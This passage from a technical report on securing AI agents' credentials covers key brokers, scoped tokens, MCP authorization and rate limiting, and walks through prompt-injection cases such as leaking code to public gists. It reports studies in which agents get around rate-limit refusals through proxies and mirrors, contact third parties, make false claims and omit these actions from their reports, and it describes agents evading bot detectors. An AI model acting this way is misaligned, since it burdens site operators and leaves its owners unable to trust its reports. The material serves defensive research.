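| CapSeal | Key disclosure, unauthorized use and delay in scripted runs on local servers | Protection of the broker in secure hardware; SSH tests on real remote machines |
| Sidecar (Maiti) | Exposed keys in the existing fleet, before any sidecar | The sidecar itself, with its limits on destinations, request rates and sizes |
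| Aegis OS | 80 attacks on macOS and Linux, 30 of them aimed at credentials | A version that runs agents in small virtual machines in the cloud |

Jin and colleagues tested CapSeal with scripted prompts that asked for an API key. Two baseline systems that had direct access to the key disclosed it in every trial, and CapSeal never did. This shows that CapSeal prevents this kind of disclosure, but because the trials were scripted, it doesn't show how often real agents reveal keys. In the SSH tests, neither CapSeal nor the baselines disclosed a secret, so those tests show no improvement. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command, which is negligible next to the half-second to two seconds that Zhao gives for a typical model response.

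Maiti's measurements show why a sidecar is needed more than how well it works. An automated audit on 11 March 2026 found 12 keys in one agent's shell start-up file, along with configuration files full of credentials that any program on the machine could read. The company fixed the four most serious findings the same day. But according to Maiti's comparison, the hardened machines in use still kept keys in ordinary files with tighter permissions, and the company was still moving to the new architecture that included the sidecar.

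He is therefore inferring from the design, plausibly, that the sidecar eliminates this kind of exposure. He also claims that the full architecture addresses nine of eleven known attack patterns, but he matched attacks with defences on paper and did not repeat the attacks.

Zhao tested Aegis OS most extensively. None of his 80 attacks against it succeeded, including 10 attempts to read credential files, 10 to send tokens to outside sites and 10 to misuse tokens on permitted sites. He notes that all 80 succeeded by construction against an unprotected agent.

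A more informative comparison is with a sandbox modelled on those in existing coding tools. With network access on, it let through four of the ten attempts to read credential files and all 20 of the attacks that used tokens. It restricted which files the agent could reach but left the GitHub token in an environment variable.

Zhao wrote both the attacks and the defences, so an outsider might find attack routes that he did not consider. He reports that a configuration error in his earlier Linux tests hid the agents' working folders, which made two categories of attack fail whether or not the defences worked. He corrected the error and ran the tests again. Checking that legitimate work still succeeds, as the positive control in the vault experiment does, helps to expose this kind of false pass.

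### Misusing a connection without the key

A broker prevents the agent from giving away a key, but an attacker can still trick the agent into misusing its access, which is known as the confused deputy problem. *AI Identity* makes the same point about OAuth, which checks only that a token is valid and has the right scopes.

Kenney and colleagues estimate how much of each threat remains with their vault in place by rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. For a secret pasted into a prompt, the score falls from 25 to 4. For prompt injection it falls only from 25 to 12, and for a connector with too many permissions from 20 to 15. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, but as the vault's makers, Kenney and colleagues have little reason to exaggerate the risk it leaves.

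In an example from Zhao, a coding agent works on a company's private code, and a proxy adds the agent's GitHub token only to requests for GitHub's API. The same API also lets users publish text as a gist, a snippet that anyone can read. If the token's scope covers gists, a prompt injection can make the agent copy private code into a public gist, even though the proxy never exposes the token to the agent and the request goes to the permitted domain.

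Aegis OS therefore ties each secret to particular operations and paths as well as a domain. A token might allow the agent to read and create issues in one organization's projects, but not to delete them or publish gists. Before the proxy checks a path, it converts it to a standard form, so that an address cannot begin in a permitted folder and then lead back out of it. This guards against the kind of mistake found in Browser Use, where the check and the browser read the same address differently. The proxy also scans the address and up to 64 kilobytes of the request's body for text that looks like a key. It looks for placeholders too, because a placeholder in the wrong part of a request, much like a canary, is a sign of a leak.

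Ten of Zhao's attacks tested these rules. Four sent the token to other permitted sites, four tried forbidden operations or paths on GitHub, and two hid a credential in an otherwise permitted request. Aegis OS blocked all ten. When Zhao switched off this component and left the others running, all ten succeeded. This disabled the domain binding, the path rules and the scanner together, so the result does not show how much each contributes.

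CapSeal can also restrict the content of a request by requiring it to match a fixed structure. Its tests provide little evidence about whether this prevents misuse, because no unauthorized actions occurred with CapSeal or with the two baselines that held the keys directly. The reported 95% interval for the rate of unauthorized actions is 0 to 3.7% for each system, which corresponds to about 100 trials.

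Zhao describes two problems that rules for paths don't solve. An agent that may create issues can still put private source code in one, and a scanner that looks for keys will not recognize ordinary code or disguised text. The proxy also cannot read the path or body of an encrypted request unless the program sending it trusts the proxy's certificate. Some older command-line tools need extra configuration to trust it.

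One response is to involve the user in the decision. Under *aiAuthZ*, the user signs each message to the agent, and every tool call carries a reference to the latest verified message. The gateway then checks the rules for that user before the action takes effect. An injection that arrives during a genuine task would still run under that user's session, so the rules would have to forbid the harmful action. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes human approval for individual actions. Its keys stay in hardware and trusted software chooses the destination, two features borrowed from passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on the user's device.

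Approval only helps if people read the requests. Zhao analysed logs of 52 coding sessions from one organization, with 28,087 tool calls, and calculated that a prompt before every change would have interrupted the agent on 53% of those calls. He argues that users who see so many prompts learn to accept them without looking. Aegis OS's rules would have prompted on 1.1% of the calls. Much of the reduction comes from letting the agent edit an isolated copy of the files without asking. But requests to permitted destinations also go out without a prompt, so the agent could post an issue that contains private code without anyone reviewing it first.

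## Scoped tokens

A broker hides a key from the agent, but the key still permits everything it did before, including the public gists in Zhao's example. To prevent such misuse, the company has to give the agent a credential with fewer permissions, limited according to the task.

### What the token permits and what the task needs

Each action an agent takes on an outside system consists of an operation, such as sending an email, and its arguments, such as the recipient and text. The agent's tokens determine which combinations of operation and arguments are permitted. A prompt injection that takes over the agent can make it carry out any permitted action, whether or not the task needs it, so the most an attacker can do is carry out the harmful actions that the tokens permit.

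Narrowing a token removes pairs from S. Removing pairs that lie outside T limits the attacker without affecting the task. Once S has shrunk to T, the harm in H ∩ T is still possible, and any further cut makes the service refuse legitimate requests. T can include harmful actions because someone has to fix it before the agent has read anything. It must therefore contain every action that might turn out to be right, and some of these will turn out to be wrong.

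Suppose the support assistant has to answer a customer who asks about her parcel. It only needs to send mail about her order to her address, but an ordinary "send mail" scope lets it send any text to any address. An attacker could use that extra access to send phishing mail under the company's name. A token tied to the customer's address would block mail to anyone else.

The same restriction does not stop a stranger who writes to support and gets the assistant to fetch another customer's record and send it to him, because the task requires a reply to his address. The flaw is that the database token permits lookups of every customer. If the token covers only the record that matches the sender's address, the assistant has no other customer's data to send.

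| Tokens the assistant holds | Phishing mail to outsiders | Another customer's record sent to a stranger | False customs notice sent to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send to anyone, look up anyone | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Send to the sender only, look up anyone | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| Send to the sender only, look up the sender only | Blocked | Blocked | Possible |

The false customs notice, which the assistant copies from a falsified tracking page, gets through in every row. It is inside T because it goes to the right person and concerns her parcel.

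### What OAuth can limit

Under OAuth, an authorization server issues the access token, and a resource server, which holds the mail or other data, checks it on every request. Besides its scope, the token can have an expiry time, and a client that needs to work for longer can use a second credential, a refresh token, to get new access tokens. An access token can also have an audience, the service it is meant for, so any other service that receives it should reject it.

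A token with all three limits is still a bearer token, which a thief can use at the right service until it expires. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension from 2023, ties the token to a private key that the client keeps. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token. For each request, the client signs a short proof that contains the request's method and address, the time, a fresh identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint and rejects reused proofs. A thief who copies only the token cannot produce the proof. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) points out that the proof covers the request's method and address but not its body.

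Expiry, audience and DPoP mainly limit what a thief can do with a copied token. They do little to stop a hijacked agent, because it sends its own valid token to the right service before the token expires, and its own software signs the DPoP proof. Scope limits both the thief and the hijacked agent.

Scopes are usually coarse labels. A company that wants finer rules can put a policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent (OPA), behind the service. The service sends the token's contents and the request details to this separate program, which returns a decision based on rules that the company maintains outside the service's code. The set S then depends on these rules as well as on the token.

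### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Authorization remains optional in the 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the specification that deals with tokens. Local servers that communicate with the client over standard input and output should not use it and should instead take their credentials from the environment, where an agent may be able to read them, as in Zhao's sandbox comparison.

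For remote servers that do use authorization, the rules on audience are strict:

- The client must name the MCP server it wants to reach, both when it asks for authorization and when it requests the token. It must do so even if the authorization server ignores the name.
- The MCP server must check that each token was meant for it, and reject any other.
- An MCP server that calls a further service must get a separate token for that service. It must not pass on the one it received from the client.

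Suppose the support assistant connects to an MCP server run by a dishonest parcel-tracking company. Each request gives the company a token. If the customer database's server accepted tokens meant for other services, the company could use this one to read the records. The audience check prevents this. The ban on forwarding tokens helps prevent the same misuse, since a service that accepts forwarded tokens has to accept tokens issued for other services. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that binding tokens to an audience helps only when the authorization server supports it. It also recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't set a lifetime.

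The specification's rules on scope are mostly recommendations. A client should request only the permissions it needs. When it first contacts a server without a token, the server should reply with the scopes that the request requires. If the server names none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, which is meant to be minimal but may include more than it should. If the client later tries something its token does not cover, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask the authorization server for a token with broader scope.

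That larger token should include the old scopes as well as the new one. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, presents this accumulation as a way to support agents that work for hours across several systems. It spares users from repeated consent, but S grows over a session while T changes with every task. An assistant that needed permission to issue a refund in the morning may still hold it in the afternoon, when it opens an email from a stranger. A company that wants S to match T has to start each task with a fresh token.

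### One request under four kinds of authorization

Hagverdiyev set out to measure what narrower tokens change once a model has given in to an injection. An ordinary test runs the agent afresh under each setting, but models vary from run to run. One setting may happen to face a request to delete a file while the other faces a harmless read, and the difference in harm then says little about the settings. His method, paired replay, holds the request fixed:

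1. The model receives the user's task and the list of tools, and chooses how to fetch the material it needs.
2. The tool returns the material, which contains an injected instruction.
3. The model chooses its next request, and the test software freezes the operation, the resource and the arguments.
4. The software restores the service to the same starting state before each trial and submits the identical request under each of four modes.
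5. If a mode refuses the request, the model sees the refusal and gets one more decision. This last step is no longer paired, because the model may choose differently each time.

The four modes are a broad bearer token, a scoped token, DPoP and OPA. The broad token has a valid signature, audience and expiry time but no limit on actions or resources. The scoped token adds a list of permitted actions and resources. The DPoP mode requires a signed proof in addition to that list. The OPA mode leaves the decision to the external policy engine and refuses the request if the engine returns no valid answer.

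Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, each with an injection meant to destroy something, disclose something, act on the outside world or widen the agent's authority. He ran each scenario ten times on five small local models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Seven runs never reached the injection and 19 produced invalid decisions, leaving 6,374 valid ones. The table shows how often the models chose an action outside the user's task and what happened to those requests.

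| Model | Requests outside the task | Harmful requests carried out, broad token | Same, in each of the three scoped modes | Safe continuation after a refusal, scoped token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 (35.5% of valid decisions) | 0 | 595 of 636 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 | 484 of 522 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 | 491 of 629 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 | 83 of 154 |
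| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 | 113 of 113 |

The five models made 2,054 requests outside the task. With the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of them, and the other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to authorization. In one case, the requested calendar did not exist. The three scoped modes refused all 2,054. The paired design avoids counting the 405 failures as successes for the scoped token, which would overstate its benefit.

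Hagverdiyev regards the zeros as expected, since a service that correctly checks a list of permitted actions will refuse anything else. The gap between the second and fourth columns is more useful. The models gave in equally often in every mode because the request was the same, and only the service's response differed. DPoP and OPA did no better than the plain scoped token, but the main experiment had no stolen tokens for DPoP to stop and no rules that needed a policy engine. In separate scripted checks, the DPoP implementation handled all eight cases correctly, including a stolen token and a reused proof, and the OPA implementation handled all 21.

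In the attacked runs, the models made 2,463 requests that the task permitted, and all of them passed the authorization check in every mode. This result depends heavily on the setup, because the experiment supplied the exact permitted actions and resources for each task in advance. A company that has to guess T would sometimes guess too narrowly and block legitimate requests.

The median round trip to the service took about 2 milliseconds with the broad token, slightly less with the scoped token, 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds with DPoP, and 14 to 24 milliseconds with OPA. DPoP looks faster only because the service checks the scope first and rejects bad requests before it verifies the proof, so these figures do not isolate the delay each mechanism adds. Even OPA's delay is small compared with a model's response time.

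#### Did the agents finish their work?

A "safe continuation" in the table's last column means that after the refusal the model either made a permitted request that worked or used no tool at all. In one scenario, the user wanted a summary of a file, and the injection told the model to delete it. After each scoped mode refused the deletion, the model did nothing further. The software scored this as safe but did not check whether the user got the summary. Hagverdiyev had planned to measure safe task completion in the main experiment but states that he did not.

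He did score completion in a smaller test on six tasks from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With injected content, the benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and in none of 24 with the scoped one. The agent completed its task in 5 of 24 runs with the broad token and 6 of 24 with the scoped one. Without injection, it completed 9 of 24 with either token. There is no sign here that scoping reduces completion, but the model failed most tasks anyway, so the test could hardly have shown a reduction. About a third of all runs ended because the model produced an invalid request.

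The results from small models also don't show how much scoping matters for stronger ones. Hagverdiyev ran the scenarios on two hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (253 valid decisions) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (234). Neither chose an action outside the task, so there was nothing for the scoped tokens to block. The injections were simple fixed texts, so the result does not show that these models would resist an attacker who adapts.

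Contrary to Hagverdiyev's expectation, paired replay did not give more precise estimates than fresh runs. When the scoped token's outcome is always zero, the difference between the two modes equals the broad token's outcome, which has the same variance whether the requests are paired or drawn separately. The advantage of paired replay here is that it removes doubt about which request each mode received.

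In an early pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, which exposed a further gap in static scopes. A static scope is a set of permitted pairs and does not record how often the agent has used each one, so it allowed both payments. To block the duplicate, the service has to keep a record of past payments.

### Authorizing the arguments

A scope such as "transfer money" covers every transfer of any amount to anyone. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that finer scopes cannot fix this, because a call's arguments can combine in too many ways to list, amounts are continuous, and some values do not exist until the task is under way. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her credit card balance, no scope written in advance can state the amount.

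Their system, PAuth, derives the permission from the task. Suppose the user writes: if my balance at Citi is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account. PAuth handles the task as follows:

1. The user signs the text, so the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive it.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
3. Ordinary code reduces the program to a slice, a description of the one call that this bank should expect. Chase expects a transfer to the user's Citi account of the Citi balance divided by four, provided that the balance exceeds 1,000.
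4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an envelope, a signed record of the value and how it arose.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, checks that 1,200 exceeds 1,000, divides by four, and accepts.

If an injection makes the agent request $301 or name another recipient, the call does not match the slice, and Chase asks the user about that specific transfer, such as whether to send $301 to this account. Under OAuth, she would decide whether the agent may make transfers at all. PAuth tries to compute the set T from the user's own words and makes S equal to it.

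The translation in step 2 is the only probabilistic step. If the program breaks the grammar, the server lets the model try twice more. If those attempts also fail, the server authorizes nothing and every call goes to the user. Sharma and colleagues argue that a wrong translation will nearly always cause an unnecessary question rather than a breach, because a faulty rule would have to match the attacker's account number and amount by chance. This is plausible for random errors. The translating model cannot browse the web, so ordinary injections don't reach it, but it does read the tool definitions of every connected server, and the tests did not include a server with poisoned definitions.

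To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench, which has 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. They also wrote 634 calls that depart from these tasks by changing an amount or recipient, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and asked the user about each one, so the outcome depends on the user's answers. In Hagverdiyev's test, the service refused the calls outright. Sharma's calls came from a script rather than a hijacked model, which suits a system that is claimed to work whatever the agent does.

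In their original wording, which is close to how people tend to write, 71 of the 100 legitimate tasks ran without a question to the user. The other 29 left something out or referred to a file, for example by asking the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels". After Sharma and colleagues rewrote the tasks to spell out every value, all 100 ran without questions. They used GPT-4.1 for the translations and found no errors with three other models on part of the benchmark. The translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 US cents per task, depending on the model. The design also unavoidably reduces privacy, because every server involved has to see the text of the task.

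PAuth suits the support assistant less well than the bank. Its rules treat anything a language model composes, such as the text of a reply to a customer, as a value that no slice can predict, and any call that contains such a value goes to the user for approval. The company's standing task, to answer the support mail, also doesn't specify the recipients. Someone would have to approve almost every reply, so PAuth is better suited to issuing the refund at the end of a conversation than to sending the replies.

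### Excess privilege in skills

Skills often run with all the rights of the user's own account, so S can be very large. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for skills that use more of S than the task requires. They call a sensitive action over-privileged if the user's request does not authorize it or if the agent can complete the request without it. The classification therefore depends on the request. For example, sending a report to a chat channel is acceptable if the user asked to share the report, but over-privileged if she only wanted to read it.

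One reported skill tracks work sessions and charts them. When a user asks for the past week's chart, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, along with details of the machine, its network settings and its command history.

The detection tool SkillScope maps each skill's written instructions and code into a single graph of actions. A language model then picks out the actions that seem to exceed the skill's stated purpose. For each of these, the tool generates user requests that would lead to the action. It runs the skill twice per request in an isolated environment, once unchanged and once with the action removed. Another model judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

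Wu and colleagues tested the tool on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of them over-privileged. It found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the others, for an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 94.5%. The best of six existing scanners scored 86.9%, though these mainly look for malicious skills. The tool then flagged 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or about 9.6%. The researchers checked 300 of the flagged skills by hand and confirmed about 94% after weighting. They could not say how many over-privileged skills the tool missed in the marketplaces.

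The share is higher than the one Chen and colleagues found for credential leaks, but SkillScope counts a broader category, any sensitive action that the request did not call for. The excess came from the written instructions in 5,541 of the flagged skills and from the code in 1,498, with some skills having both, so a scan that reads only the code would miss most of it.

SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that the excess actions run only when the request calls for them. On the labelled skills, this cut the cases of over-privilege from 472 to 54 (88.6%), and the agent still completed every legitimate task tested. However, the rewritten skill depends on the model to follow a condition written in plain language, and some of the remaining 54 cases arose because the model did not apply that condition when it was surrounded by other text. With a scoped token, the service enforces the limit whatever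 the model has read. A company can use SkillScope to find which actions a skill needs, then write a token that allows only those.

### Human approval for what remains

If a harmful action is inside T, the scope permits it and the service accepts it. Rules about where data may go can catch some of these actions, such as posting private source code in a public issue. For others, a person has to review the action before it takes effect.

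Approval requests work best when they are rare and the user can judge them. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. A user who confirms each call has to check values she never specified, such as an intermediate balance, and will probably soon switch on automatic approval. Zhao's logs of coding sessions are consistent with this. Narrow tokens help by allowing most requests to be settled without asking the user, so that the few that remain get some attention.

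Even so, approval is a weak last barrier. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that its red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find faults, bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard during a year of tests on deployed agents.

The support assistant could sensibly send routine replies under the narrow tokens and hold any reply that contains a payment link or promises a refund for a clerk to review. The clerk would then see the false customs notice before the customer does. She may not stop it, though, if she checks it against the same falsified tracking page, because the notice appears there too.

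## How rate limits are bypassed

A scoped token controls which operations an agent may perform, but usually not how often. Rate limits exist because a few million lookups on the carrier's tracking site could copy the carrier's records or take the site offline, even though a single lookup is harmless. Attackers bypass these limits mainly by making their requests appear to come from many visitors. Agents also bypass them with no attacker involved, because a model trying to finish a task may look for a way around a refusal.

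### How a limit counts

A common way to limit request rates is the token bucket. Its tokens are counters, unrelated to access tokens. The service keeps a bucket for each visitor, which holds at most C tokens and gains ρ tokens per minute. Each request uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses further requests. Websites normally do this with the status code 429, "too many requests".

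Suppose the carrier sets C = 10 and ρ = 10, or one new token every six seconds. The support assistant has been idle overnight, so its bucket is full. Eleven customers write in at the same moment. The carrier answers the first ten lookups immediately, refuses the eleventh, and would accept it six seconds later. The most that one visitor can get through in T minutes is

N(T) = C + ρT

which comes to 20 requests in the first minute and 610 in the first hour. The capacity allows short bursts, and the refill rate sets the long-run average.

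Every limit also depends on what the service counts as one visitor. Besides addresses, accounts and keys, it can count sessions, which are series of requests linked by a cookie. Any of these can lead it to misidentify visitors. Everyone in an office may share one address, so one busy colleague can use up everyone's allowance. Accounts and keys are more stable, but they work only where visitors have to log in, and they protect the service only if opening another account takes some effort. Requests made with a stolen key also count against its owner's allowance. Sessions are the easiest to replace, because the visitor's own browser stores the cookie.

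The basic bucket also charges one token for every request, however much work the request causes, which leaves room for denial of wallet.

### One visitor with many identities

If each of n identities may make r requests a minute, together they can make n × r. At the carrier's refill rate of 10 a minute, 500 addresses can make 5,000 requests a minute without any being refused. The botnet that Mudryi and colleagues describe works this way.

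Lowering the limit helps little. To hold those 500 addresses to 100 requests a minute in total, the carrier would have to allow each address only one request every five minutes. A customer who refreshed the tracking page would hit that limit immediately, while the attacker could add more addresses. A single bucket for the whole site would protect the carrier's servers, but the attacker could empty it and shut out everyone else.

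An attacker is therefore limited mainly by how easily they can get more identities. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* that requiring agents to register does not solve the problem, because attackers can still overwhelm the service with fake accounts and botnets.

Some commercial agents routinely change IP addresses. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents to test sites that recorded every visit. The cloud version of Browser Use arrived from 35 networks and Skyvern, another browsing agent, from 34. Both services use residential proxies, which relay traffic through ordinary household connections. An address-reputation service classed no more than 2% of their addresses as belonging to data centres. A site that limits requests by address would have counted Browser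 Use as at least 35 separate visitors, and would have had little reason to suspect any of them.

The same multiplication can happen by accident. Suppose a company runs 20 support agents, each with its own account at the carrier, and programs each to stay below 10 requests a minute. Even if every agent obeys its limit, the carrier may receive nearly 200 requests a minute. No agent has access to the total. The carrier could count requests by company, but only if it knows that the 20 accounts belong to the same one.

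The company itself can fix this more easily by sending all its agents' requests through one credential broker that keeps a single bucket for each outside service. The shared count has to be kept somewhere that all the requests pass through, because a sidecar beside each agent, as in Maiti's design, would count only that agent's requests.

### Agents that keep trying after a refusal

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell University, 2026) studies what agents do when an ordinary error, rather than an attack, blocks their task. The team ran agents in containers where software could simulate errors such as a missing file, a nonexistent web page or a denied permission. In the 429 scenario, the user asks the agent to analyse a data file at a web address and summarise the findings, but the site replies that it has received too many requests. A careful agent would wait, perhaps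 try again, and tell the user if it still could not get the file.

The researchers tested four agent systems with OpenAI's GPT-5: Claw Code, Codex, HAL Generalist Agent and Magentic-One. Each system went through the 429 scenario 18 times, six times with each of three wordings of the request. A language model labelled the agents' actions using a list of 13 unsafe behaviours that the researchers had refined by hand. For five of these behaviours, the table gives the number of runs, out of 18, in which the labelling model found the behaviour at medium or high severity.

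| Behaviour after a 429 refusal | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to circumvent the refusal | 11 | 2 | 17 | 14 |
| Searched widely for other copies or hidden pages | 0 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Weakened the security of the connection | 13 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Contacted a third party, or prepared to | 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Made false or unsupported claims | 0 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

The agents tried to circumvent the refusal in 44 of the 72 runs, or 61%. This category covers proxies, mirror sites, false browser identification and repeated retries, but not a single ordinary retry. Retrying against an empty token bucket does little except burden the server. Fetching the file through a proxy is more serious, because the request then arrives from a new address with a full bucket, which gives the agent an extra identity that no one asked it to acquire. The counts do not show how many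 of the 44 runs used a proxy.

Codex had the fewest circumventions, but it made false or unsupported claims in 14 of its 18 runs. This category includes invented summaries and unfounded statements that a file does not exist. A low figure in the table's first row therefore does not mean that an agent handled the refusal well.

In one run, after several 429 responses, an agent probed the site's directories, looked in the Internet Archive and sent requests through an outside text proxy. Through these searches it found the site owner's résumé, which included an email address. The agent wrote to the owner to ask for the dataset, and was still searching the owner's GitHub account for the file when its time ran out. The email tool was simulated, so no message reached anyone.

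In an earlier trial run, a Magentic-One agent got a "page not found" error, searched a researcher's public code repositories for text files, and read one that contained a safety benchmark with questions about biological weapons. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

In the main experiments, which covered seven kinds of error and eight models, 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents mentioned only about half of these behaviours in their final reports, and they left out 41% even of those they had carried out successfully. An agent's owner may therefore not learn that it bypassed a rate limit until the service's operator complains.

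The labels are somewhat uncertain. Jha and colleagues had a second model label 150 of the affected runs, and it agreed with the original labels on whether a run contained unsafe behaviour 82% of the time. But this uncertainty is too small to explain the contrast with undisturbed runs. The same procedure found only three unsafe behaviours, two of them minor, in 406 successful runs without errors.

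A pilot with a newer model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, had similar results. It covered four of the scenarios, including the 429 refusal, and 53 of its 80 runs (66%) contained unsafe behaviour. Opus 4.8 reported its unsafe behaviours more often, leaving 32% unreported. Half the runs used a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches a stated goal. These runs contained 52 unsafe behaviours, compared with 39 in the ordinary runs. The figures combine all four scenarios, so they do not isolate the model's response to rate limits.

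Better models may not solve this. Among the OpenAI models tested, attempts to get around remote restrictions rose with each generation and with model size, and more reasoning effort did not reduce unsafe behaviour overall. It is safer for the software that runs the tool calls to block further requests to a site until the waiting period is over. This would stop the retries, but not requests to a mirror site under another name. Because errors made runs two to three times as long, Jha and colleagues also considered ending a run after a set number of steps. In their preliminary analysis, this prevented unsafe behaviour only when it also greatly reduced the number of completed tasks.

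### Signed identity

A service could count all of an operator's requests together if every agent declared who runs it. On the web, such declarations have long been voluntary. A site can list the pages that automated visitors should avoid in a robots.txt file, and a program can name itself in the user-agent line of each request. But a program can ignore the file or give a false name. When Fayolle and colleagues published a robots.txt file that excluded automated visitors, all six web agents they tested entered anyway. The only tool that obeyed was a conventional scraping program that respects the file by default.

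A public dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to determine who sent a request. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading its blocks. Kumar and colleagues describe the alleged tactics as rotating network addresses and impersonating other visitors. Perplexity denied the accusation, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken an outside browser service's traffic for Perplexity's, and that an assistant that fetches a page because a user asked about it is not a crawler.

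Both companies had a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cloudflare sells bot protection and Perplexity's product depends on reading other people's pages. They disagreed about whether the requests came from Perplexity, a factual question that outsiders could judge only from indirect signs. They also disagreed about whether a site may refuse an agent that acts for a person, which is a policy question that would remain open even if everyone agreed on the facts.

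Web Bot Auth is an emerging mechanism that lets a site verify which operator an agent's request comes from. The operator signs part of each request with a private key, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key. Anyone can copy the name in a user-agent line, but producing the signature requires the private key. The site can then apply one rate limit to the operator, whatever addresses its agents use.

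Request signing works only for agents that take part. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use, Perplexity's Comet and Skyvern among those that do not, and notes that participants can choose which requests to sign. Fayolle and colleagues found signature headers on requests from OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. If Perplexity had signed its requests, the signatures would have identified them, but a missing signature would not have shown that the disputed requests came from someone else.

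Operators also have a reason not to identify their agents, because a site that uses identification only to block visitors puts honest agents at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's two free controls against AI bots on a test site and sent seven browsing agents to it. Six completed their tasks, and only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, was fully blocked, probably because it identifies itself.

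### Recognizing agents that do not sign

A site can use fingerprinting to identify undeclared agents from their technical and behavioural traits. Wang and colleagues built a test site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students made 546 in total. The researchers recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser, such as screen size and installed fonts, and 50 features of behaviour, such as typing rhythm and scrolling. They used this data to train a classifier to tell the agents from people and from one another.

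The browser features alone gave an F1 score of only 0.82, because several agents run in the same ordinary browsers. The behavioural features gave 0.999, and both together gave 1.000. The agents were easy to recognize because none moved the mouse as a person does. The pointer jumped directly to where the agent clicked. Several also pasted whole blocks of text, or typed with only a few milliseconds between keys.

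These scores come from tasks that were included in the classifier's training data. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the remaining one, the score for behaviour alone fell to 0.63–0.80, though the score for the combined features was still 0.93–0.97. A real site would also receive visits from agents that were not in the training data, and from a wider range of people than the students of one university. The combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance, and a fast program can copy many pages in that time.

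Fayolle and colleagues avoided this delay by using only data from a single visit. Their classifier identified the type of visitor with 60% accuracy from network addresses alone, 45% from the details of how the visitor sets up its encrypted connection, 93% from browser features, and 99% from all the evidence together. The human visits all came from two computers running Linux, so the test gives little evidence of how often the classifier would mistake an unusual human visitor for an agent.

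A site that can detect an agent may still be unable to block it. The same researchers protected their sites with widely used defences, including CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs. When using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, OpenClaw and the Claude browser extension got past all of these defences, although the classifier could still identify them. Some agents' advertised stealth modes made them easier to detect.

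These detectors were tested on agents that make little coordinated effort to hide. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built a more capable agent to test bot defences. The table shows how released detectors performed.

| Detector | Ordinary agents or browsers | Stress-test agent |
|---|---|---|
| FP-Agent's behavioural classifier | No session classed as human with any of five standard or modified browsers | All 30 sessions classed as human |
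| AgentShield, which scores how visitors fill in forms | 139 of 139 sessions flagged | 0 of 10 sessions flagged |

On a separate benchmark of 80 tasks on websites with commercial protection, the stress-test agent gained access in 71 cases (89%), compared with 77% for the best earlier result. The AgentShield figure is based on only ten sessions, and a detector that caught about a quarter of such visits could plausibly have flagged none of them. But the results agree with one another, and they show that a near-perfect score against today's ordinary agents is poor evidence that a detector would stop a determined attacker.

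Timing between actions remained a usable signal. When a form revealed a new field, the stress-test agent took 3.3 to 4.2 seconds to respond, while people took 2.2 to 9.0 seconds. A defender could look for such regularity, although these ranges also come from only a handful of sessions. Detectors trained on simpler imitations of human typing and mouse movement did no better than chance against the new agent, but recovered some of their accuracy after being trained on its output. Defenders therefore need examples of an evasive agent before they can reliably detect it.

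### Charging each visitor

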